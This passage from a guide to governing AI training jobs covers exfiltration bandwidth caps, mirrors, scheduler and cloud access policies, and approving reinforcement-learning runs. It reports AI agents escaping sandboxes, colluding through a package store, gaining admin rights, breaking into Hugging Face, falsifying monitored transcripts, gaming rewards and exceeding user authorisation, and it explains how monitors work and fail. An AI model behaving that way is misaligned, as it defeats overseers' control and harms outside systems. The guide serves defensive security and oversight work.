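| The same model at 1 bit per weight | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
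| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| M, with 200,000 records of five kilobytes | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| An adapter | 200 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 160 seconds |

The second row matters because a thief can compress the weights before sending them out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work which found that compression to about one bit per weight is likely feasible, partly because the thief can retrain the model afterwards. The 18.5 days in the first row is therefore an upper bound, and a laboratory that relied on it might have little more than a day to respond.

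Defenders can also use compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that weights are generally harder to compress than text, so a laboratory that compresses its legitimate text outputs can set a lower cap on outgoing data. This helps less with other kinds of output. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) estimates that the high network requirements of systems that handle media besides text greatly increase a thief's chance of success.

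The limit also has to apply to the cluster as a whole. If the laboratory's GPUs sit in 128 machines and each machine may send 10 megabits per second, together they can send 1.28 gigabits per second, so they could send out the 2-terabyte model in about three and a half hours. Traffic between the machines doesn't need such a limit, which would make training impractically slow.

The SL5 draft places systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights in what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft gives no figure for the limit, so each organisation sets its own based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The limit should make theft take unacceptably long for an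 attacker, even if undetected.

If nobody is watching, outgoing traffic must be limited to about 32 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem, for the compressed trillion-weight model to take a year to leave. Some of the draft's other suggestions make more sense under such a low limit, such as summarising results inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They also leave open how a laboratory could train one model across several sites under these rules.

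The last two rows of the table show that a bandwidth limit cannot protect small files or secrets. Sending out Ana's adapter would take under three minutes, all of M under 15 minutes, and a password a fraction of a millisecond. Algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, can also leak through conversations or visible screens, according to a RAND report on them. Protecting small files and secrets depends on the destination list and on limits to what each permitted channel will carry. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends quotas and enforced formats alongside rate limits. For example, a metrics channel could accept a fixed set of named numbers and reject free text.

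### Meeting legitimate needs for outside access

Researchers will look for ways around a closed network if it stops them from working. They most commonly need access to software, because training scripts often download libraries when they start. The usual solution is an internal mirror, which is a local store of approved packages. A separate process fetches each package from the internet, checks it and adds it to the mirror. Jobs can only read from the mirror.

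Many mirrors fetch a missing package when a job asks for it. This is convenient, but it may let a job without internet access send data out by choosing part of the address that the mirror requests. For jobs on M, the mirror should contain only packages that the laboratory has already fetched. A researcher who needs a new package at midnight then has to wait, but importing new versions of popular packages every night would avoid many of these delays.

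The language team has to collect W from the web, which it can do on machines that have internet access but no route to M, C or any weights. The pages then go into a staging area. Thiergart and colleagues require automated screening there before outside data enters the internal network, with human review of any flagged data. They admit that current screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so W could still contain malicious documents after staging.

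These limits are harder to apply to a job in which a model practises using the web. A stored collection of pages is enough for many tasks, and using it sends nothing out. OpenAI allows live fetching for some research workloads only case by case, through the same controlled service that provides its cached access. The laboratory could do the same, and give jobs with live access made-up data and a model whose loss would do little harm.

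Collaborators often ask for a copy of a model when they only need to use it. The laboratory can instead give them an account for querying the model, so the weights stay where they are. If a partner does need the file, it should go through a reviewed gateway, which is an export service that records the file's hash, the recipient, the reason and the approver. The gateway should be the only route out for weights, and it should accept only models that have been through promotion.

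### Tracing Ana's job

Suppose Ana submits her usual fine-tuning job. It loads M and the starting model from internal storage and gets its libraries from the mirror. One library tries to send usage statistics to its developer, and the firewall drops the connection. Training continues because the script doesn't need a reply.

Ana has also copied code from a public example that sends results to an outside tracker. The firewall blocks that connection too, and this time the script stops with an error after four minutes. She replaces the address with that of the tracker inside the cluster and restarts the script. The second run saves its first checkpoint in the medical team's folder at about 1:15. At 3:00, it prints a malformed patient record to the debug log, which only the medical team can read.

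The next morning, Ana's agent tries to copy the final checkpoint to the open folder so that a colleague in the language team can test it. The copy fails because the agent's role does not allow writing there. A copy job under Ana's own name also fails, because the checkpoint carries M's label. She then asks to have the checkpoint promoted to the medical section of the registry, and Carla approves the request. The colleague still can't load the model. Ana can run his test questions herself, but the answers may contain patient details, so Carla has to review them before he sees them.

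A week later, one of the two hospitals that supplied M asks for the model. Its request has to go through the gateway, and Carla first checks whether the agreement allows the laboratory to give one hospital a model trained on the other's patient data. If it does, the laboratory sends the model on an encrypted disk, because transferring its 70 billion weights would occupy the whole 10-megabit connection for 31 hours.

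## Extra approval for training highly capable models

The rules on data, compute and destinations rely on a training job doing roughly what its script specifies. This is less true of reinforcement learning, because the model chooses its own actions during training. The training software gives the model a task, some tools and a scoring rule, which together make up a reinforcement-learning environment. The model attempts the task many times, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

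If the tools include a command line, any command the model writes runs with all the job's permissions. Suppose the language team trains a model to fix software bugs, and the job can install packages from the internal mirror. The model might find that the mirror also accepts uploads, or that a password in a settings file opens another team's storage. If using the password leads to a higher score, training will make the model more likely to use passwords it finds.

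A permission that was safe for an earlier model may be unsafe for a more capable one. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Approval for some runs therefore has to depend on the model's capabilities as well as the resources the job is allowed to use.

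### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The problems had started at least two months earlier, in training runs. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through Artifactory, the package store, and failed.

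A few days later, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the store. They shared a login for installing packages that also let them create files, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw and used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this activity around that time.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop. About a week later the store crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents found a new way to leave notes. Some then found another flaw and reached the internet, where they collected login details that people had accidentally exposed. They used these to get into Hugging Face's production systems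 between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face a day later.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Many of the agents had been given tasks that, by mistake, were impossible. OpenAI describes them as looking for the solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, they were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended.

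The attack is also relevant to training, although it took place during an evaluation. The model that came up with the new way of leaving notes had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and the unintended internet access existed, and it may have learned then that such channels were useful.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts. Their review did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's repairs, so what is known about the training runs comes from OpenAI alone.

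### What OpenAI required in August

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

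OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, set out new conditions for training. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs. Some conditions were already requirements, but others were targets or unfinished work.

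| Measure | Status in August | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes | Required | Jobs that run untrusted code, including code written by a model |
| Network isolation | Added controls in place | Higher-risk and untrusted jobs |
| Strictest security level | Required, with many jobs paused until they met it | Astra and all hacking-related work |
| Monitoring | Required | Training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol; all use of Astra with tools |
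| Alert within 30 minutes | Target | Concerns that the monitoring finds |
| Evidence of aligned behaviour during training | Required, but with no stated pass mark | All stages of training |
| Better security logs and constant automated attack tests | Being introduced | Research systems |
| Automatic stop if nobody answers an alert | Being introduced | Evaluations |

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and tool use. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

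An hour could therefore pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That is long enough for all of M to leave the laboratory, so monitoring can't replace the limits on outgoing traffic.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, where inference means running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its weights. If the language team's bug-fixing run uses 256 GPUs for ten days, it takes 61,440 GPU-hours. If 70% of that goes to the model's attempts, monitoring them would add about 8,600 GPU-hours, which should be budgeted from the start.

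Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the July incident, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test. Agents may also tamper with what a monitor reads. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

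### Authorising the environments

A job request should list its reinforcement-learning environments as well as its datasets, because a badly built environment can teach a model to cheat. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

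By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploitable scoring to broken tasks. Reviewers had to recertify any environment that had needed repair before it could be used in another training run.

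Anthropic found that some flawed environments still remained in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed the automated monitors' correct flags as false positives. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. If the laboratory's software correctly flags 40 of its 400 environments, a reviewer who wrongly dismisses one flag in five leaves eight flawed environments in use, and the model may attempt each one thousands of times. The laboratory could let one reviewer confirm a flag but require two to dismiss it, neither of them the environment's author.

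An experiment by Anthropic suggests that training on exploitable environments can make a model misbehave. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward, though another language model simulated the results of every tool, so no real system was under attack. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The researchers used only flawed environments, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few would do in a normal mix.

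Before certifying an environment, a reviewer at the laboratory should check that the task has a solution, since impossible tasks preceded much of the misuse at OpenAI. The reviewer must also check that the model cannot edit the scoring code and that each run has its own login with only the rights the task requires. If the tools can search C, the trained model gets C's label. The certificate should identify the environment by its hash, so that any change requires a new review.

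If a model's score falls whenever a monitor objects during training, the model may learn to avoid the monitor and keep the bad behaviour. When Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after its own incidents in the summer, it built a classifier for them, modified to avoid this incentive. At the end of August, some environments were still paused, awaiting manual review.

### The September pause

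On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a misconfigured name server to reach the live internet. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the model used that access to query a public chatbot. Business Today reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models.

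During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's services. These let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, which doesn't rule out a harder route. It made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

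These weaknesses were present a month after OpenAI announced its stricter requirements. Whoever approves a run should therefore ask for the results of a recent attempt to break out of the actual sandbox using the most capable model available, not just a list of the controls.

Since October, OpenAI has trained its most capable models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages in which the models practise browsing. OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not explained what would count as better.

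The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood published further findings on 22 October from a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

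OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what the user had authorised. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so cancelling a release does not settle whether the base model may be trained further. The laboratory's record for a base model should include problems found in earlier runs that started from it, so that the next approver sees them.

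### A safety case for a training run

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to argue in writing that a system is safe enough to operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing it, and counts training and fine-tuning as development.

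On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making a safety case for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: alignment work should make the model less likely to attempt something harmful, containment should stop the attempts it does make, and monitoring should catch those that succeed. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they were not yet required.

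By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. But a model can become much more capable during a single training run, which falls entirely within the research stage. For a long run, someone should have to accept the safety case before training starts, and again at set points before it can continue.

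For the language team's run, the claim might be that the model can train for another 15,360 GPU-hours without doing serious harm outside its sandbox. The three parts combine roughly as follows:

P(harm) ≈ P(attempt) × P(escape | attempt) × P(no timely stop | escape)

The bar means "given that". If the chances were 10%, 2% and 10%, their product would be one in 5,000. These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory could only estimate them roughly, but writing them separately shows how much the argument depends on each part.

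The last factor, the chance of failing to stop the model in time, is the easiest to get wrong. A model skilled enough to break out of its sandbox is probably also better than average at hiding from a monitor. If that raises the chance to 50%, the risk becomes one in 1,000. The team therefore has to test its monitoring against a model that has already escaped, and can't rely on results from ordinary runs.

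A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it, which would lead developers to underestimate the first factor. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run. They also advise against showing automated graders the model's reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that scores well.

The safety case should also list the events that would invalidate it, such as contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated. If one of these events occurs, whoever is on duty has to pause the run. At OpenAI in June, the staff on call knew that agents were using the package store as a message board, but they had to judge for themselves whether that was serious enough to stop an evaluation.

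### Matching the approval to the run

The laboratory can sort its models into three levels by giving them tools and testing how well they hack. A basic model solves almost none of the tasks, and an advanced model solves some. A model is critical if it can break into well-defended systems or if the laboratory can't rule that out. A model that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train counts as advanced until someone tests it. A laboratory that works on biology would also need a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

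| Model | Tools | Network access | Approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Approved template |
| Basic | Code in a sandbox | Package mirror | Approved template with certified environments |
| Basic | Browser | Live internet | Team lead and a security reviewer; made-up data only |
| Advanced | None | None | Team lead; test the result before giving it tools |
| Advanced | Code in a sandbox | None | Team lead and a security reviewer; certified environments and monitoring |
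| Advanced | Code or browser | Mirror or stored web pages | The same, plus a break-out test of every service within reach |
| Critical | None | None | Safety case, accepted by the laboratory's director and an outside reviewer |
| Critical | Code or browser | None, or stored web pages | The same, plus certified environments, monitoring and a break-out test |
| Advanced or critical | Any | Live internet | Refuse |

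Dmitri should not be the security reviewer, because he set up the sandbox and would be judging his own work. These approvals are in addition to the usual ones, so a job on M still needs Carla's agreement or an approved template. When an AI agent submits the job, the person it is acting for must request the extra approval.

The language team's run starts from an advanced model that can write code and reach the mirror. The laboratory approves the run in four stages of 15,360 GPU-hours, or two and a half days each. At the end of each stage, the job saves a checkpoint and stops while someone repeats the hacking test. If the model breaks into a well-defended system in the test after the second stage, it is classed as critical and the third stage has to wait for a safety case. Other jobs could use the 256 GPUs during a one-day review, but the GPUs would sit idle if the team insisted on keeping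 them.

Anyone on duty may pause a run, but restarting it should require approval from the people who originally approved it and evidence that they understand what caused the problem. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over the package store. It had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not realized that the agents were cooperating.

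### Who judges the conditions

Some evidence suggests that these gates are useful. Anthropic's review found defects in environments that were already in use, and OpenAI's break-out tests found routes to the internet before training resumed. Both companies also accepted delays, and OpenAI said in August that the harm to its research was great, so the conditions were more than a formality.

But the companies write these conditions themselves, run most of the tests and decide whether the results are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders may reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI says its judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group, which doesn't commit it to a review every time. A company under pressure from a competitor could lower its own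 thresholds or accept weaker evidence without breaking any rule.

Legal frameworks don't yet fill the gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with Californian and European law in mind, applies to models it has released. It covers internally used models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability, which suggests that the company considers voluntary rules insufficient.

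Outside reviewers see only what a company agrees to show them. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also admits that it had to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

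Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common standards would make it harder for one company to lower its thresholds quietly, though a body the companies control would still be judging its own members.

The fictional laboratory would rarely train a critical model, so it could get a more independent decision fairly cheaply. It could agree in advance to pay the outside reviewer the same fee whatever the decision, and to let the reviewer run a break-out test and choose which transcripts to read. The reviewer should also be able to refuse the run, and to tell the laboratory's board if the director goes ahead anyway.

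## Enforcing the rules at submission and during the run

The laboratory now has rules for submitters, data, compute, destinations and highly capable models, and software has to apply them to every job. The software should make some checks at submission, when the request lists what the job will use. It has to continue other checks during the run, because a script can do things the request doesn't list.

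### From request to running job

Suppose the laboratory sets up a policy service, a program that examines each request before the scheduler queues it. At 11 p.m., Ana submits her usual fine-tuning job on M, requesting 64 GPUs for ten hours.

The service authenticates Ana from her login and ignores any name in the request. It looks up her role, which covers training on M, and reads the labels of M and the starting model. The combined label allows only medical research and the destinations on M's list, which include the medical team's folder she named. The team has enough GPU-hours left. The request matches a template Carla approved, so it can go ahead while she is asleep. When a request needs human approval, the automatic checks run first, so Carla doesn't spend 15 minutes on a job the software would refuse.

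The job then waits in the queue without access to any data. When machines become free at 2:20, the service repeats its checks, because Ana's role could have expired or Carla could have withdrawn the template in the meantime. It then issues credentials for this job alone. The job can read one version of M and the starting model, create files in the approved folder, and read its own earlier checkpoints, but it cannot open Ana's other files.

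Each credential lasts an hour, and the service replaces it every 30 minutes. If Carla withdraws her approval at four o'clock, the service stops issuing replacements and the job loses access to M within an hour. Records already in the machines' memory stay there, so in an emergency the operators should cancel the job as well. Shorter lifetimes would limit the damage from a stolen credential, but they would make jobs more dependent on the service. With these settings, an outage of up to 30 minutes cannot interrupt a job. A longer one could stop Ana's job before it saves, which would waste up to 128 GPU-hours.

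If the scheduler evicts the job and restarts it, the service runs the start-up checks again and allows only the hours that remain. If Ana wants 128 GPUs or another ten hours, she has to make a new request, because nobody approved the larger job.

### The policy in pseudocode

The laboratory could write the whole policy roughly like this:

```
decide(request):
    who = authenticate(request)
    rights = current rights of who
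    if who is an agent:
        rights = rights ∩ rights of its principal ∩ rights for its task

    inputs = datasets + starting model + environments
    for each input:
        refuse if it has no label or its hash has changed
        refuse if rights do not include training on it

    label = combine(labels of the inputs)
    refuse if the purpose is not in label.purposes
    refuse if any destination is outside rights or label.destinations
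    refuse if the job exceeds the size cap or the team's balance

    unless an approved template matches:
        wait for every approval that the data, compute and model require
    queue the job

start(job):
    repeat the checks in decide
    reserve the GPU-hours
    issue credentials for these inputs and destinations only
```

Ben asks to fine-tune a model on C, the customer conversations. The nightly account also trains on C, and its role lets it write to only one folder. The promotion software checks that folder for models to add to the product section of the registry. One night, somebody changes the settings so that the account's model goes to the open folder instead.

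| Check | Ana on M | Ben on C | Nightly account on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Known | Known | Known |
| Right to train on the inputs | Yes, as a medical researcher | No, his role covers only W | Yes, for its one approved job |
| Purpose | Medical research, allowed | Not reached | Product improvement, allowed |
| Destination | Medical team's folder, allowed | Not reached | Open folder, not allowed |
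| Size and budget | 640 GPU-hours, available | Not reached | Not reached |
| Approval | Matches Carla's template | Not reached | Not reached |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |

Ben cannot get around the refusal by giving "product improvement" as his purpose, because the service checks his role first. The refusal message should give the reason and name the owner of C. Otherwise he may waste time changing other parts of the request.

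The nightly request fails because neither the account's role nor C's label allows writing to the open folder. If the request named the right folder and only the script contained the wrong one, the destination check would pass, but the job would wait for approval because the changed script no longer matches the template. If a busy reviewer approved it, the storage system would still reject the write because the job's credentials cover only the approved folder. Ideally, each restriction in the request is also enforced on the running job.

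### What Kubernetes can check

A Kubernetes role lists kinds of object and the actions its holders may take on them. A binding grants the role in one namespace or across the whole cluster, as Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains. Dmitri can use a role and a binding to let Ana create jobs in the medical team's namespace, but not to limit those jobs to 64 GPUs or to M, because a role does not restrict the contents of the objects she creates.

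Rules on an object's contents require an admission policy, which tests each new or changed object against a short expression before the cluster accepts it. In an example from Kubernetes, the policy accepts a deployment (a set of identical running copies of a program) only if it specifies five copies or fewer. The laboratory could use such policies to limit a job's GPUs, require a particular service account, and reject any storage volume that isn't on a list.

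An admission policy has no effect until an administrator also creates a binding for it, according to DevOpsCube's *How to Implement Native Admission Policies in Kubernetes*. The example above applies only to deployments, so if Dmitri copies it and changes only the expression, users can avoid his limit by submitting a job or by directly creating a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. His rule has to cover every kind of object that can start code.

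An expression also cannot look up a checkpoint's lineage or the medical team's remaining balance in an outside database. Kubernetes admission webhooks make such checks possible by sending the object to another program, which could be the laboratory's policy service, and waiting for its response. Anyone who can change the webhook settings can read every object that enters the cluster and sometimes alter it, according to the Kubernetes documentation, so this permission should be as rare as Dmitri's own. A user who can edit a namespace's labels may also be able to switch the namespace to a more lenient security policy.

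Even with good admission policies, anyone who can create workloads in a namespace can gain access to its stored secrets, volumes and service accounts. The Kubernetes developers advise administrators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak and to separate work that needs different levels of trust. Jobs on M therefore need their own namespace, without the nightly account. Dmitri should also turn off the default that gives every pod a token for its service account, since few training scripts need to send commands to Kubernetes. He should also block privileged pods, which can take control of the machine they run on and interfere with other teams' jobs there.

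In a stricter design, researchers have no permission to create workloads. They send requests to the policy service, which creates the jobs and chooses the service account, volumes and image itself. Ana then cannot attach the wrong secret, but the policy service needs broad rights, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

### Slurm's plugins and tokens

Slurm administrators can add their own checks with a submission plugin, usually a short script. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the controller runs the plugin on every submission, whichever command the user typed, and the plugin can log, change or reject the request. For example, it could reject any job submitted without a time limit.

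Slurm has no standard field for a dataset, so the laboratory might ask users to name theirs in an environment variable, a named setting that the script receives when it starts. However, only sbatch, the command for batch jobs, sends these variables to the controller, so they are missing for interactive jobs. SchedMD's sample code examines a variable only when the variables are available, which is reasonable for a harmless setting. A data check written the same way would let every interactive job through, so the laboratory's plugin should refuse a job when the variables are missing.

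SchedMD also offers a command-line filter that can read the variables for every kind of job. The filter runs on the machine where the user typed the command, as a support engineer explains in SchedMD's *Can't get/set environment in job_submit.lua* (2021). It can help Ana fill in her request correctly, but it shouldn't make the final decision, because a program that submits jobs over the network bypasses it.

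The plugin handles changes to existing jobs in a separate function. If Dmitri writes a check for submissions but leaves that function empty, Ana may be able to submit an acceptable job and then edit it into one the plugin would have refused.

The script must also be fast, because the controller runs one copy at a time and can do little else until that copy finishes. The script can't wait for Carla's approval, or even for a slow server. One solution is for the policy service to decide in advance and save the decision in a local file, so that the plugin only has to confirm that the job matches an approved entry.

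Programs can submit Slurm jobs over the network with a token, which is signed text containing a username and an expiry time. Whoever holds the signing key can put any username in a token, including that of root, the account with unlimited rights. SchedMD's *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication* describes the ability to create tokens as "the power of root on a cluster". If a site doesn't trust its login system with that power, SchedMD recommends an authenticating proxy, a server that applies the site's own rules and forwards only permitted requests. The proxy needs a token that can act for any user, so an attacker who takes over the proxy gets the same power.

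AWS's *Slurm REST API*, a guide to a sample cluster, shows how such a token can spread. A scheduled task creates a new root token every 30 minutes and stores it where automated programs can fetch it. Each token expires after an hour, so a stolen copy soon stops working, but anyone with access to the store can fetch the next one. The nightly account only needs to submit one kind of job, but a root token would let it do anything on the scheduler.

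Ordinary users can create their own tokens, which last 30 minutes unless they ask for longer. In 2021, SchedMD's support staff told customers that administrators could not set a maximum lifetime (SchedMD's *JWT token questions* (2021)) or revoke one token without replacing the signing key for the whole cluster (SchedMD's *Question about JWT authentication* (2021)). Newer versions may differ, but administrators can avoid both problems by preventing users from creating tokens and having the policy service issue short-lived ones.

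None of this changes which files a job can open. SchedMD explains that once a job is in the queue, the proxy is no longer involved and the job runs with the user's ordinary Linux permissions. A job that Ana submits for W can therefore still read M. The laboratory could create a separate Linux account for work on M, with access only to M, the starting models and the medical team's folder, and have the proxy submit Ana's medical jobs under it. Her jobs on W would run under another account that cannot open M. The proxy would then have to log Ana as the submitter, because Slurm would record only the project account.

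### Conditions on a rented cluster

Cloud providers sell training as a service, with access rules that can depend on some parts of a request. On Amazon's SageMaker, users need an administrator's permission to create training jobs. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI identity-based policy examples* shows how to attach conditions to that permission. The administrator can require a certain private network, encryption key or type of machine, and can also require network isolation, which cuts the training code off from the network. Another condition limits a job to read-only access to one directory.

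If the directory condition allows a directory, it also allows everything below it, regardless of ordinary file permissions. AWS also warns that training code with its own file-system client can reach any directory on a permitted file system. M and C should therefore be on separate file systems, and the laboratory could also restrict jobs to approved code.

A laboratory cannot control the output folder in the same way. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* lists a condition for the key that encrypts a training job's output, but none for the folder or for the container image, which packages the code with its libraries. The laboratory has to restrict the folder through the storage permissions of the role under which the job runs. An encryption key that only the medical team can use adds a second barrier, because Ben cannot then read a checkpoint that ends up in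 the wrong folder. The key protects only files that the service encrypts, not copies that a script uploads itself.

Submitters also tell SageMaker which role their job should use, and they need permission to pass that role to the service. detection.fyi's copy of the attack-detection rule *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* describes passing a role as a known way to gain extra privileges. If Ben may pass any role, he can choose one that can read C. An AWS example policy for its web console lets the user pass any role to SageMaker, create roles and attach permissions to them. That policy may suit Dmitri, but giving it to Ben would undo the other restrictions.

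Tags, the short labels that users attach to cloud resources, need similar care. A rule might give team A access to every job tagged with its name, but a user with permission to edit tags can change who has access by changing the tag to team B. If the laboratory stores its data labels as tags, only the policy service should be able to write them.

| Mechanism | A rule it can express | A rule it cannot express |
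|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes role | Ana may create jobs in this namespace | Her jobs may use at most 64 GPUs |
| Kubernetes admission policy | Jobs here may use at most 64 GPUs | The script may not print patient records |
| Slurm submission plugin | Every job must state a time limit | A job on W may not open M |
| SageMaker condition | The output must use the medical team's key | The output must go to this folder |

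### Binding the job to its submitter

A policy service or web portal that creates jobs for everyone usually has more rights than any one user. It can therefore become a confused deputy, which is a program that misuses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. An agent that trains on patient records for Ben, who isn't allowed to use them, is another example.

The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he calls a nearly true story about the computing company Tymshare. Users there could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update a billing file that users could not change. According to UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

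A training portal can fail in this way. Suppose it runs every job under one account called trainer, which can read W, M and C. Ben types the path of C into the portal's form. The storage system confirms that trainer may read C and supplies the data. Every component has followed its rules, but Ben gets a model trained on customer conversations.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a similar gap between cloud services. A storage rule that trusts a service authorises the service but not the person who configured it. AWS recommends adding a condition on the account or resource the service is acting for. The laboratory's storage system therefore needs to identify the job and its submitter as well as the portal.

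Amazon offers a version of this in SageMaker Studio, its web workspace. When the feature described in AWS's *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio* is turned on, a training job runs in a session that belongs to the person who submitted it. Administrators grant individual users or groups access to storage locations, and the activity log shows on whose behalf the job acted. The session lasts seven days by default, and the job cannot outlast it. That is long enough for the laboratory's 72-hour jobs, but a session could keep running for days after its owner leaves the laboratory, so the leaving procedure should end it.

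This would stop Ben from training on C, but Ana's job on W could still read M, because her session gives it access to everything she may open. The laboratory therefore needs to limit each job to the rights that its submitter has and that its approved request requires. The credentials in the pseudocode combine these two limits.

Adding the submitter's name to a log helps trace access but doesn't prevent it. In the older Studio Classic, several users can share one role, and the log then shows only the role. Administrators can add the user's name (AWS's *Monitoring user resource access from SageMaker AI Studio Classic with sourceIdentity*), but the setting is off by default. Turning it on would help Dmitri find out that Ben had read C, but Ben could still read it because the shared role can open the files.

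Binding also depends on identities that nobody can borrow or reuse. On Kubernetes, users with the impersonation right can act as somebody else, and users who can request tokens for a service account can act as that account. If Ana leaves and a new employee gets her username, the new employee inherits any Kubernetes permissions that administrators forgot to remove. Permanent staff numbers would be safer than usernames.

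### Changes between approval and execution

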